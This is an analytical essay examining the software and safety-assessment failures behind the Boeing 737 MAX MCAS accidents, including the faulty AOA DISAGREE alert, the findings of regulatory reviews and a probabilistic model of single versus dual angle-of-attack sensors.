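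The same update included other changes, several of which the FAA lists as changes to the autopilot's low-speed behaviour and says were unrelated to the accidents. It could easily have included a fix for a harmless old bug too. The companies would have had to record that fix, but not announce it publicly.

The lack of public reports of coding errors is almost no evidence that the flight control computer's software as a whole had none. The computer runs the autopilot and much else besides MCAS, and it would be surprising if that much code matched its requirements at every point. A problem got past careful work even in the updated software. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light for the stabilizer trim came on when it shouldn't have, because the two computers were working from slightly different input data. Boeing revised the software, and the FAA described the problem in its August 2020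 summary, without saying whether it came from the code or the requirements. By then, regulators around the world were watching the aircraft. Before the crashes, a similar fault would probably have stayed in the companies' records.

Bergstra and Burgess's sentence is reasonable for the narrowest claim if "certainly" is changed to "very probably". It doesn't support the other two claims, and their second paper doesn't distinguish them.

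### What the silence does to case (b)

The authors used the argument to help set aside case (b), in which people followed the process correctly but it let through an error that small changes could fix.

But their definition of case (b) covers an error in "the MCAS algorithm or the MCAS software component". The media's silence is relevant only to the component, meaning the code. An error in the algorithm is a mistake in what the engineers asked for. By January 2020, newspapers had been reporting for months that MCAS relied on one vane and could repeat its commands, and Boeing had announced changes to both. The silence therefore did not rule out an algorithm error, which fitted the news reports.

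It is debatable whether the changes count as "relatively minor", as case (b) requires. Comparing two vanes and limiting MCAS to one command per event might qualify. The work that followed the June 2019 test, which made the two flight control computers check each other, doesn't sound minor. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Gates it was "a huge deal". But that work dealt with failures inside the computer, and Boeing could have corrected the algorithm's behaviour on the accident flights without it.

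To exclude case (b), Bergstra and Burgess needed evidence that people had departed from the process. A lack of news about bugs can't provide that evidence, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could have.

The lack of any public report of a coding error also affects case (a), which they kept. They thought a properly followed process could have changed the software through, for example, more rigorous testing or formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification). If the code already met its requirements, more testing against them would have changed nothing that mattered on the accident flights. Any process flaw that contributed to the crashes would then be in the requirements or in the work of the people who wrote and reviewed them.

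## What does the faulty AOA DISAGREE alert show?

One mismatch between the MAX's software and its requirements became public. It was in the software for the pilots' displays, not in MCAS. Boeing knew about it for more than a year before the Lion Air crash without telling the FAA or the airlines.

When the two AOA vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds in flight, the words AOA DISAGREE should appear on both pilots' main displays. Boeing added this alert to the 737 NG in 2006, after customers asked for it, and intended every MAX to have it too. Airlines could separately buy the AOA indicator, a dial that shows the angle itself. On the MAX as delivered, the alert worked only if the aircraft also had the dial. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, about 200 of the 250 MAXs delivered by November 2018 lacked the dial and so had no working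 alert. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the dial.

### How a correction disabled the alert

The detailed history comes from the House committee, which relied heavily on a letter from a lawyer for Collins, the company that wrote the display software. Collins had an interest in sharing the blame with Boeing, but the committee also cites both companies' review records and problem reports.

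In January 2014, a joint review led to a Boeing requirement that the alert should depend on the indicator. In June, Collins engineers noticed that the written requirement did not say whether it should, and asked Boeing to clarify. In November, Boeing decided that the alert should work without the indicator. The software that Collins delivered in January and April 2015 followed that decision.

In May 2015, Boeing reported a different problem. The alert could appear together with the display flag that means one side has no valid AOA reading, even though the alert needs two valid readings to compare. In July, Collins changed the software to check for the AOA indicator on the display before showing the alert. This solved the reported problem, but it also meant the alert could never appear on an aircraft without the indicator.

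| AOA indicator fitted | Vane readings | What Boeing wanted | After the July 2015 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Valid, more than 10 degrees apart | Alert | Alert |
| Yes | One side invalid | No alert | No alert |
| No | Valid, more than 10 degrees apart | Alert | No alert |
| No | One side invalid | No alert | No alert |

Boeing retested the software, found the reported problem solved and accepted the change on 29 July 2015. Nobody seems to have tested the case where an aircraft had no AOA indicator and its two AOA readings were valid but far apart.

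### Requirement error or implementation error?

Boeing said on 5 May 2019 that the display software had not correctly met the requirements for the alert (ASDNews, 2019). KNKT also calls the fault an implementation error, while the FAA's Technical Advisory Board called it a requirements issue.

The dates suggest an implementation error. Boeing had decided what the alert should do, and the code behaved that way in April 2015 but no longer did by the end of July. But the requirements made the mistake easier. Boeing had changed its mind once, and the original text left out the point that Collins later got wrong. When Boeing began repairing the alert in November 2018, it sent Collins revised design requirements, which suggests it thought the text needed work too.

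Boeing's phrase "the software delivered to Boeing" omits that Boeing had tested and accepted the software. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that everything else still works, should have caught the error. A test of the alert on a simulated aircraft without the indicator would have failed immediately. Traceability should also have led whoever wrote the July change back to the November 2014 decision.

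Measuring structural coverage would not have exposed the error, because a test with no indicator and no alert still covers the added condition. KNKT notes that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the problem during development and certification. According to the House committee, Boeing later changed its verification and validation processes because of the error.

### Who knew, and when

Boeing discovered the error during routine tests in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, and opened a problem report on 10 August. An internal review, which included engineers and pilots, concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the correction could wait for a display update planned for 2020, when the larger MAX 10 was due to enter service. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed, but nobody told the agency itself.

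In October 2017, a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". The colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, a notice to airlines about problems in service, because Boeing did not consider the matter a safety issue. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a pilots' manual that still described and pictured a working alert. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, told the House committee in 2019 that he was not sure why Boeing had not notified its customers.

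| Who learned of it | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and Collins | August 2017 | Boeing's tests and problem report |
| The FAA | Soon after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018 | Boeing told it |
| Airlines and pilots | 6 November 2018, in part | Boeing's bulletin on false AOA readings |
| The public | Late April and early May 2019 | News reports, then Boeing's statements |
| The public, with the history from 2014 and 2015 | September 2020 | The House committee's final report |

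The sources differ slightly on when Boeing told the FAA. The House committee says Boeing briefed the agency before the bulletin, while AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) says it did so afterwards. Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA for 13 months* gives the delay in its headline, but it was nearly 15 months counting from the problem report.

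In the bulletin, Boeing listed the alert among the possible signs of a bad reading, "if AOA indicator option is installed". A pilot would naturally take this to be the intended design. For almost six months, the public could learn that the alert depended on the option, but not that this dependence was a defect.

Boeing also brought the repair forward. It sent Collins the revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the new software a little over three months later, on 25 February 2019. Boeing had previously put off this work for nearly three years. It delivered one aircraft with the new software before the FAA grounded the fleet.

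In late April 2019, news reports suggested that Boeing had deactivated the alert. Boeing denied having done so "intentionally or otherwise" in a statement published as Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* (2019). Six days later, it disclosed that its engineers had known of the problem since 2017.

### The alert's part in the two accidents

KNKT includes the alert among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. It lists them in chronological order, not by importance, and defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

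Its main argument concerns maintenance on the night before the crash. The captain of flight 043 logged all three warnings that he had seen as messages or lights, and KNKT thinks he would most likely have logged AOA DISAGREE too, had it appeared. Working from the captain's log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the speed and altitude sensors, ran a test and released the aircraft. Unlike the maintenance procedures for the speed and altitude messages, the procedure for AOA DISAGREE calls for a check of the AOA values, which would have exposed an error of 21 degrees.

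A working alert would have exposed the bad sensor only if somebody had done the check properly. The Jakarta engineer skipped a leak test that his procedure required, and the engineer in Denpasar could not show that he had tested the replacement sensor correctly. Still, the alert would have directed the Jakarta engineer to the right part of the aircraft. The House committee considers the alert the most important of three missed chances to find the bad sensor, ahead of the tests at the Florida repair shop and in Denpasar.

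The alert might also have helped the crew of flight 610. The aircraft's vanes already disagreed during the take-off roll, so the message should have appeared about ten seconds after lift-off, well before MCAS first activated. KNKT says that its absence significantly reduced the crew's awareness of the situation. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s knew the message, and the manual listed it as a feature of the MAX, so they had some reason to think the vanes agreed when it didn't appear.

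It is less clear that the crew would have acted differently. The AOA DISAGREE checklist only warned of possible speed and altitude errors, which they could already see, and called for no action. They also didn't know that MCAS existed, so they had no reason to connect a bad vane with the trim.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane read 59.2 degrees higher than the right, according to the NTSB, almost six times the difference needed for the alert. The pilots got no such warning, according to AirInsight's summary of the Ethiopian final report. The vanes agreed until shortly after take-off, so maintenance could not have caught this fault, and the alert could have helped only the crew, who had Boeing's bulletin to go by. According to passages of the final report on AeroInside, the investigators could not even establish whether the crew had noticed the speed and altitude messages. The flight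 recorder did not log those messages, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of them.

The NTSB was more concerned about the number of warnings on both flights than about the missing AOA DISAGREE alert. In September 2019 it recommended that the FAA require diagnostic tools to help pilots respond when several alerts appear at once. The pilots might have overlooked an AOA DISAGREE alert among the others, although it would have indicated their common cause more directly than any of them.

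### Was the alert necessary for safe flight?

Boeing has consistently said that the faulty alert was not a safety issue. In its May 2019 statement, reproduced by Runway Girl Network, the company called the alert supplemental information and said that pilots' actions, checklists and training rely on other instruments. A Boeing safety review board reached the same conclusion in December 2018, and an FAA board agreed in February 2019.

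Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, wrote to Congress in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX. Aircraft without a working alert therefore did not conform to the design the FAA had certified.

Boeing's case is reasonable for 737s without MCAS, which flew for decades before the alert existed. On the MAX, a faulty vane could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer, so an early warning was more valuable. According to KNKT, one of Boeing's considerations in 2017 was that the aircraft would still produce maintenance alerts for a stuck or bent vane, but the Lion Air vane had a different fault, miscalibration.

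Boeing's December 2018 conclusion is harder to defend, because by then the company knew what a false reading could cause MCAS to do. In its favour, Boeing was already replacing the software.

Boeing and KNKT can both be right because they were answering different questions. An alert can be unnecessary for safe flight, as flight 043 showed by landing without it, yet its absence can still make a crash more likely when something else fails. Boeing acknowledged to the House committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure. The committee accepted that the alert was not safety-critical and wrote that Boeing's handling of it may not have directly endangered any aircraft. The committee's view is difficult to reconcile with calling the missing alert the most important missed chance to find the faulty sensor.

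### What outsiders could learn from it

Bergstra and Burgess wrote in January 2020 that an implementation error in MCAS would have reached the media. By then, the media had already reported one in the display software, six months after the Lion Air crash and almost 21 months after the problem report. Before the crash, the lack of media reports was not evidence that the software had no such errors, because the people who knew about this one worked for Boeing or Collins and had decided that it could wait. This supports treating a lack of reports as evidence once a crash has brought scrutiny, but the missing alert was easier to notice than most coding errors would be, because airlines could compare their displays with their manuals.

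Boeing's reaction to the alert also makes its silence about any coding error in MCAS more informative. Within about a week of the first news reports, it pointed to the software its supplier had delivered. It was evidently willing to blame its supplier in public, at least for something it considered harmless, but it never made a similar claim about MCAS.

The alert also limits what a finding that the MCAS code was correct can establish. The error was in the display software, a separate system that used data from the same vane. If KNKT is right, a coding error contributed to the Lion Air crash even if none caused the MCAS activations. Bergstra and Burgess set aside process flaws that had no link to the accidents. The botched change to the display software is easy to mistake for one of these, because its link to the Lion Air crash involved a maintenance log in Jakarta and could not have been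 found by studying MCAS.

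## What flaws did reviewers with inside access find?

The AOA DISAGREE alert failed because of a coding mistake, but the reviewers who read Boeing's files on MCAS found flaws mostly at an earlier stage, when engineers decide what could go wrong with a function and what will protect the aircraft if it does. The fullest account comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the panel of regulators that the FAA set up after the second crash.

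### How the panel worked

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the panel's 28 members. The FAA sent only people who had not worked on certifying the MAX. The panel met three times between May and September 2019, for four weeks in total. Boeing and FAA staff briefed it, and it spent two weeks reviewing the compliance documents that Boeing held.

The panel separated observations (facts it noticed) from findings (conclusions it drew). Members could add recommendations without the others' agreement. Export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some material from the panel, so an analysis it reports not seeing may still exist. But Boeing was cooperating and had a strong incentive to hand over any analysis that would have helped its case.

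The panel also knew which function had failed and could start from there. The FAA and its European and Canadian counterparts had already reviewed Boeing's development assurance for the MAX, and the panel described its work as a more focused, "event-driven" supplement to those reviews.

### Three revisions and one failure analysis

Boeing's engineers wrote the MCAS requirements as part of the Speed Trim System requirements and revised them as the design changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared the revisions with the safety work.

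| Revision | What it contained | Safety analysis the panel saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only, as on the 767 military tanker, which already had a version of MCAS | Failure analysis and system safety assessment |
| D | Low-speed values added during flight tests | None |
| E | The version on the certified aircraft | None |

Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it added the low-speed values. This is reasonable for a single command, because the stabilizer has less effect in slow air and a large movement there can disturb the aircraft less than a small one at high speed. It is much less reasonable for repeated commands, because two of the new low-speed commands could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit, and the same stabilizer setting has more effect as the aircraft speeds up in a descent.

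Boeing's single and multiple failure analysis, which traced how failures in one system would affect the rest of the aircraft, had another gap. For the angle of attack, Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one vane stops working and the other gives a false reading. It rated this as potentially catastrophic, but KNKT says Boeing accepted the risk because two independent failures were so unlikely to coincide. Boeing treated milder vane failures as covered by this case, and did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

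Some rough arithmetic shows why a worst case doesn't cover the others. If a vane gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance that two independent vanes both fail in a given hour is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion, so the double failure is acceptable. A single bad vane is 100,000 times as likely and is acceptable only if its effects are mild. MCAS made those effects much more severe, and Boeing's analysis could not have shown this because it left out single vane failures.

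KNKT's account of the paperwork is slightly different. It says that Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees and recorded the ratings as unchanged in a requirements document, but did not update the stabilizer's system safety assessment. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a document can record that a rating is unchanged without including the analysis behind it. In both, the formal safety assessment still described the weaker MCAS when the aircraft went into service.

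### The hazard ratings and the simulator tests

Boeing first rated the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, using pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, once during a windup turn and once in level flight. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping.

The ratings depended on where in the flight envelope the failure happened. The operational envelope extends beyond the normal one to conditions an airliner seldom meets, such as a windup turn.

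| Failure | Boeing's rating |
|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabilizer to its limit when it shouldn't, in the normal envelope | Major |
| MCAS moves the stabilizer for three seconds when it shouldn't, in the normal envelope | Major |
| MCAS activates when it shouldn't, in the operational envelope | Hazardous |
| MCAS doesn't work when needed | Minor |

KNKT contradicts itself about what Boeing did after raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It writes in its factual section that pilots tried the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it "minor", so the more severe high-speed rating still determined the overall result. But it writes in its analysis that Boeing simulated only 0.6 degrees. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) also mentions a new pilot evaluation in the simulator after the change. It therefore seems more likely than not that Boeing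 simulated one full command, although both agencies relied on Boeing for this information.

The simulator tests also left out the false sensor reading. The engineers moved the stabilizer directly, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no messages about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of the cause. That is a sensible way to isolate one hazard, but it removed the distractions that made the movement hard to recognise on the accident flights. KNKT reports that when investigators added the false reading in December 2018, crews had trouble getting through the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

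The simulator did not reproduce the forces on the hand wheel, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, so no one could have learned from it how hard the wheel might be to turn in a badly mistrimmed aircraft.

Boeing also made the "hazardous" rating easier to satisfy. A hazardous failure may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours, but Boeing counted the small chance that the aircraft would be in the operational envelope at the time, which it took to be one in 1,000. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an engineer's blog post on the official findings, works out the result:

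permitted rate of MCAS malfunctions = (1 in 10,000,000) ÷ (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10,000 flight hours

This is ten times as lenient as the limit of one in 100,000 for the "major" rating, so the more severe rating imposed no extra restriction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the one-in-1,000 figure comes from FAA flight-test guidance, where it is meant to help choose test cases. The review did not consider using the figure a standard way to show that a system is safe.

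Multiplying the two probabilities is also a problem because it treats the aircraft's position in the flight envelope as independent of the malfunction. An MCAS malfunction can itself push an aircraft out of normal flight, as it did on both accident flights.

### How quickly pilots were supposed to react

The "major" rating depended on four assumptions, listed by the NTSB, that Boeing used for flight controls on all its aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily notice an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and that they would carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised.

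FAA guidance for test flights tells test pilots to wait three seconds after noticing a malfunction before they respond, and usually allows one second for noticing it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a prediction that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

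According to KNKT, the captain of the Lion Air accident flight began pulling on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. He did not use the trim switch until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. He therefore reacted as quickly as the guidance assumed, but by pulling the column, which no longer stopped the trim while MCAS was active.

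Boeing had some evidence that slow reactions were dangerous. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The test showed that the "major" rating was valid only for pilots who reacted in time. Boeing recorded the result in its coordination sheets for MCAS but did not report it to the FAA. The same sheets put a typical reaction at about four seconds, so Boeing could argue that it had tested its assumption and found it reasonable.

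The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA figures behind the four-second assumption. It traced the three-second reaction time to autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably appeared since then, but that manufacturers still didn't have to use them. In September 2019, it sent the FAA seven recommendations, including that Boeing redo the MAX's safety assessments to account for every alert pilots might face, and that other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to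 develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

### Assumptions outside the database

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found "numerous instances" in which Boeing's development process did not meet the objectives of ARP4754A, although Boeing's compliance plan stated that it did.

Boeing managed requirements in a database called DOORS (Dynamic Object-Oriented Requirements System), but not all of them, and some were impossible to trace. The engineers kept their assumptions in the coordination sheets, so anyone reading the system requirements in the database could not see the assumptions behind them. The process had no obvious step for checking whether those assumptions still held after a design change. The panel also saw notes in the database that read like requirements but that nobody had marked as requirements to verify.

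The assumption about trimming shows how this could matter. Boeing judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than a single activation because it expected pilots to trim fully after each one. If the database had linked that assumption to the requirement for a new command after five seconds, an engineer raising the limit to 2.5 degrees would have had a reason to ask what would happen if a pilot trimmed only partway. Someone would then have had to answer the question, though the answer might still have been wrong.

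Boeing did not assess MCAS as a complete function. It spread the safety analyses over several documents and reused parts of the NG's assessment without enough evaluation. The panel saw signs that engineers used hazard assessments to describe a design they had already chosen, rather than to help choose it. The teams that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the panel could not determine whether Boeing had an independent group coordinating that work. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how the systems worked together, but those pilots depended on the same scattered documents.

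The panel found that Boeing did not follow its own instructions for safe design. Those instructions required engineers to consider eliminating a hazard, or providing design features or warnings against it, before relying on pilots to deal with it. For MCAS, Boeing used pilot action as the main protection without taking those steps first. The panel also noted that MCAS did not compare sensor readings and had no limit on its authority that matched its hazard rating.

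### What the FAA could see

Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of NG documents, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the documents would not have shown the FAA's technical staff how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The certification plans and some of the safety documents did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speed.

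The FAA also received the hazard assessment late and only as a summary, without the assumptions in Boeing's coordination sheets. Boeing submitted it at the stage when the FAA authorises its own inspections and flight tests, which KNKT dates to August 2016, seven months before certification. The panel thought that by then the FAA could no longer influence the design of MCAS.

According to KNKT, Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that it had extended MCAS to low speed, and updated a system description that it gave to the FAA. But the specialists who dealt with flight control safety may not have known that MCAS was now stronger, because the safety assessment still described the old limit. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found in July 2020 that flight-test staff knew of the increase, while key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training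 said they did not.

Boeing removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual around the time of Revision D, which made the function much stronger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for making sure all the relevant specialists agreed to the removal.

The FAA had few people to notice any of this. The Boeing organisation that did certification work for the agency had about 1,500 staff. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA at first kept the approval of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. The House Transportation Committee obtained an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived such pressure. These findings are good evidence about working conditions,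 but they don't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The stabilizer normally trims the aircraft, but MCAS used it to change how the column felt. The panel thought that if FAA staff had understood this, they would probably have written an issue paper on it, and the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The regulators on the panel made this judgement after two crashes, but they know how issue papers work.

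### Departures from the process and gaps in it

Bergstra and Burgess distinguished three cases, and these findings fall under different ones. In case (a), a departure from the process affected the software. In case (b), the process was followed properly but let through a fixable error. In case (c), no redesign of MCAS was sure to solve the problem.

| Finding | Case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing relied on pilots before trying to design the hazard out | (a) | It broke Boeing's own instructions |
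| The safety assessment still described the old limit | Probably (a) | KNKT says Boeing did not submit the required documentation |
| Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function | (a) or (b) | ARP4754A called for it, but the FAA had accepted Boeing's process |
| Boeing could not trace some requirements and kept assumptions elsewhere | (a) or (b) | The same |
| Boeing assumed quick and correct reactions from pilots | (b) | It followed FAA guidance |
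| Boeing did no fault tree analysis of MCAS | (b), given the "major" rating | The rules required one only for more severe ratings |

The two mixed entries depend on what counts as the prescribed process. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's methods in an issue paper, and allowed Boeing to apply development assurance only to the parts of the aircraft it changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this agreement fell short of ARP4754A. An engineer could therefore have followed the agreed process and still failed to meet the guideline it was supposed to satisfy.

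The rule about relying on pilots is the strongest evidence for case (a). It does not have this ambiguity, because Boeing wrote it, and it meets the other condition, that following the process would have produced different software. Engineers who first tried to design out the hazard would have had simple options, such as comparing the two vanes or limiting the total movement. They might have rejected these, but it is hard to see why, since the second vane was already on the aircraft.

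Much of the evidence also supports case (b). The inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise found that both had followed the rules for certifying a new version of an old aircraft. Neither conclusion clears Boeing's engineering, because a company can satisfy the regulator's procedure while breaking its own. Satcom Guru goes further in Boeing's favour, finding nothing hidden or improper in the safety assessment of MCAS, only faulty reasoning that Boeing stated openly. That fairly describes the hazard ratings, but it doesn't account for the panel's finding about Boeing's instructions.

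Read strictly, case (b) requires that people followed the process without error, so one departure that mattered is enough to put the MAX in case (a). But even if Boeing had followed all its instructions, the guidance on pilots' reactions would still have been wrong, and other manufacturers were using it too. This concerned the NTSB because regulators were still certifying aircraft through the same process.

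Case (c) has the least support. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to check whether the MAX stalls safely without help from MCAS and related functions. It could not rule out that these functions amounted to a stall protection system, which would have to withstand a single failure. But the panel left these questions to the FAA, and it had no concerns about high-speed MCAS when it worked normally. The FAA's approval of the redesigned aircraft in November 2020 is further evidence against case (c), since it suggests that software that moves the stabilizer could do MCAS's job acceptably.

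### The original software

Nearly all these findings concern aircraft- and system-level work done before any requirement reached a programmer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review uses "MCAS software" when discussing the revisions of the requirements and the missing safety analysis. It bases its criticism of Boeing's development assurance on ARP4754A. It makes no finding about how programmers wrote or reviewed the code, or whether their tests covered enough of it.

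None of the reviews described here includes an audit of the original MCAS software under DO-178. KNKT had Boeing's hazard ratings and simulator results, and the NTSB examined the safety assessment. The inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight, and the House Transportation Committee reviewed decisions inside Boeing and the FAA. The FAA Technical Advisory Board examined software records, but those records were for the replacement software.

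This gap is understandable, because the reviewers had found enough in the requirements and hazard assessments to explain the crashes and had little reason to suspect the code. But their silence about the programmers and testers does not show that those people followed DO-178. If someone had signed off a test without running it, for example, a reviewer who never checked the test records would not have found out.

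## What could be inferred from the single sensor and from Boeing's fix?

Outsiders without software records could still reason from two design decisions that Boeing had made public. The original MCAS read one of the aircraft's two vanes, and the revised one would read both and shut down if they disagreed. Bergstra and Burgess tried to infer from these decisions what Boeing's engineers thought MCAS was for. They also made forecasts about the MAX that can now be checked.

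### The sensor model

The appendix to their second paper puts the angle of attack on a scale from 0 to 1, with an alarm limit, a, above which the angle is too high. Each vane is defective with probability f, independently of the other. A working vane gives the true angle, while a defective one gives a random number between 0 and 1 and so reads above the limit with probability 1 − a.

Suppose MCAS uses one vane. A false positive occurs when the vane is defective and reads high although the angle is fine, which has probability f(1 − a). A false negative occurs when the vane is defective and reads low although the angle is too high, which has probability fa.

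Now suppose MCAS acts only if both vanes read high. When the true angle is low, a single working vane is enough to prevent a false positive, so both vanes must be defective and both must read high:

f(1 − a) × f(1 − a) = f²(1 − a)²

When the true angle is high, MCAS fails to act if at least one vane reads low. Each does so with probability fa, so the probability that neither does is (1 − fa)², and the probability of a false negative is:

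1 − (1 − fa)² = fa(2 − fa)

If a high reading from either vane is enough, the same reasoning applies with the two errors swapped. The table gives all the results and an example with f = 0.001 and a = 0.5.

| MCAS acts if | False positive | False negative | Example: false positive | Example: false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one vane it uses reads high | f(1 − a) | fa | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
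| Both vanes read high | f²(1 − a)² | fa(2 − fa) | 2.5 in 10 million | 10 in 10,000 |
| Either vane reads high | 1 − (1 − f(1 − a))² | f²a² | 10 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10 million |

Requiring two high readings makes false positives 2,000 times rarer and false negatives twice as common. The appendix has errors in both two-vane formulas for false negatives, but they don't change the paper's argument. For the rule that both must read high, it gives fa(4 − a − 2f), which in the example would make false negatives 3.5 times as common instead of twice. For the other rule, it gives f²a(1 − a) and describes the probability as increasing, though it falls sharply.

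The model is only an illustration, and the example's value of f is invented. Real vanes don't fail at random. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that allowed the MAX to fly again, a counterweight inside the sensor falls when a vane breaks off, producing a high reading. Real failures may therefore cause more false positives than the model predicts. Ice or a flock of birds could also damage both vanes at once, which would make the two-vane rules perform worse in flight than the model predicts. The model also covers only a single reading, so it leaves out the repeated commands.

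### Which error is worse?

Bergstra and Burgess argue that the right rule for activating MCAS depends on its purpose. If it protected the aircraft from stalling, a missed activation could be fatal, so a high reading from either vane should be enough to trigger it. Boeing would then have to make false activations harmless in some other way. If MCAS only shaped how the column felt, a missed activation would matter little, so it should activate only when both vanes read high. They conclude that using both sensors to avoid a single point of failure has "no unambiguous meaning" until someone decides which failure to prevent.

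This is a good point, but it leaves out how often each error could arise. A missed activation can happen only when the angle of attack really is too high, which the FAA says should never occur in normal flight. Boeing's hazard assessment put the chance of being outside the normal envelope at one in 1,000. With that figure, and with f as the chance of a defective vane on a given flight, requiring high readings from two vanes instead of one would prevent about 5 false activations in 10,000 flights and add about 5 missed activations in 10 million. One vane would be the better choice only if a missed activation were about 1,000 times as harmful as a false one.

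Boeing rated false activations as more serious than missed ones. Under those ratings, the model gives no reason to rely on one angle-of-attack vane.

### Was the single vane a compromise?

Bergstra and Burgess thought it "very plausible" that engineers chose the single vane deliberately between 2012 and 2014, after weighing the alternatives. They imagined software engineers, airframe engineers and perhaps test pilots taking part. They based this only on Boeing's technical reputation.

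The best reason they could think of for the choice was that requiring both vanes to agree would have disabled MCAS too often. They also suggested that the engineers might not have known whether the MAX could be certified without MCAS. A single vane, with error rates between those of the two-vane rules, would have kept both possibilities open. They admitted this was hard to defend and said they chose to disregard the possibility of negligent oversight. A footnote in their first paper is harsher, calling software that is offered data from two sensors but accepts only one "an immediate red flag".

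In a 2015 email that the House Transportation Committee obtained, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor or whether something checked the reading. Committee members discussed the email at a public hearing in October 2019, almost three months before the date on the second paper. Faulty readings came up again in the emails and the review meeting of June 2016.

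All these questions were about what MCAS would do with a bad reading. In the published exchanges, nobody compares false positives with false negatives, or one vane with two. Even Michael Teal, who signed off on MCAS, did not know that it relied on a single vane. It seems more likely that nobody had to choose, because each flight control computer already read the vane on its own side and the hazard rating allowed MCAS to do the same. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* similarly reports that Boeing had used single sensors for other functions it did not consider hazardous.

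The dates also count against the guess. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that engineers had originally designed MCAS to activate only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. A faulty vane could not have triggered that version in gentle flight. Boeing removed the g-force condition when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because an aircraft can approach a stall at those speeds without much g-force. If this account is right, the important decision was to remove a safeguard in 2016, rather than to choose between one vane and two in 2012.

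Bergstra and Burgess were therefore right that people at Boeing knew about the single vane and accepted it. The published documents contain no evidence that this was a considered compromise, but Congress published only a selection, and Boeing could still have a study from 2012 in its files.

### The revised MCAS

The new software reads both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns off MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System for the remainder of the flight. A light alerts the pilots, and mechanics must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. According to the FAA, Boeing based the 5.5 degrees on sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. When the difference is smaller, another filter prevents an oscillating signal from one vane from triggering MCAS.

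In the terms of the model, this is a further rule, which Bergstra and Burgess call a guarded reading. A false activation now requires both vanes to fail in nearly the same way. The cost is that MCAS becomes unavailable whenever either vane is defective, which has probability:

1 − (1 − f)² = f(2 − f)

In the example this is about 20 in 10,000, twice the rate of false negatives when both vanes must read high. The rate is higher because a defective vane still causes a shutdown even when its reading is on the correct side of the limit.

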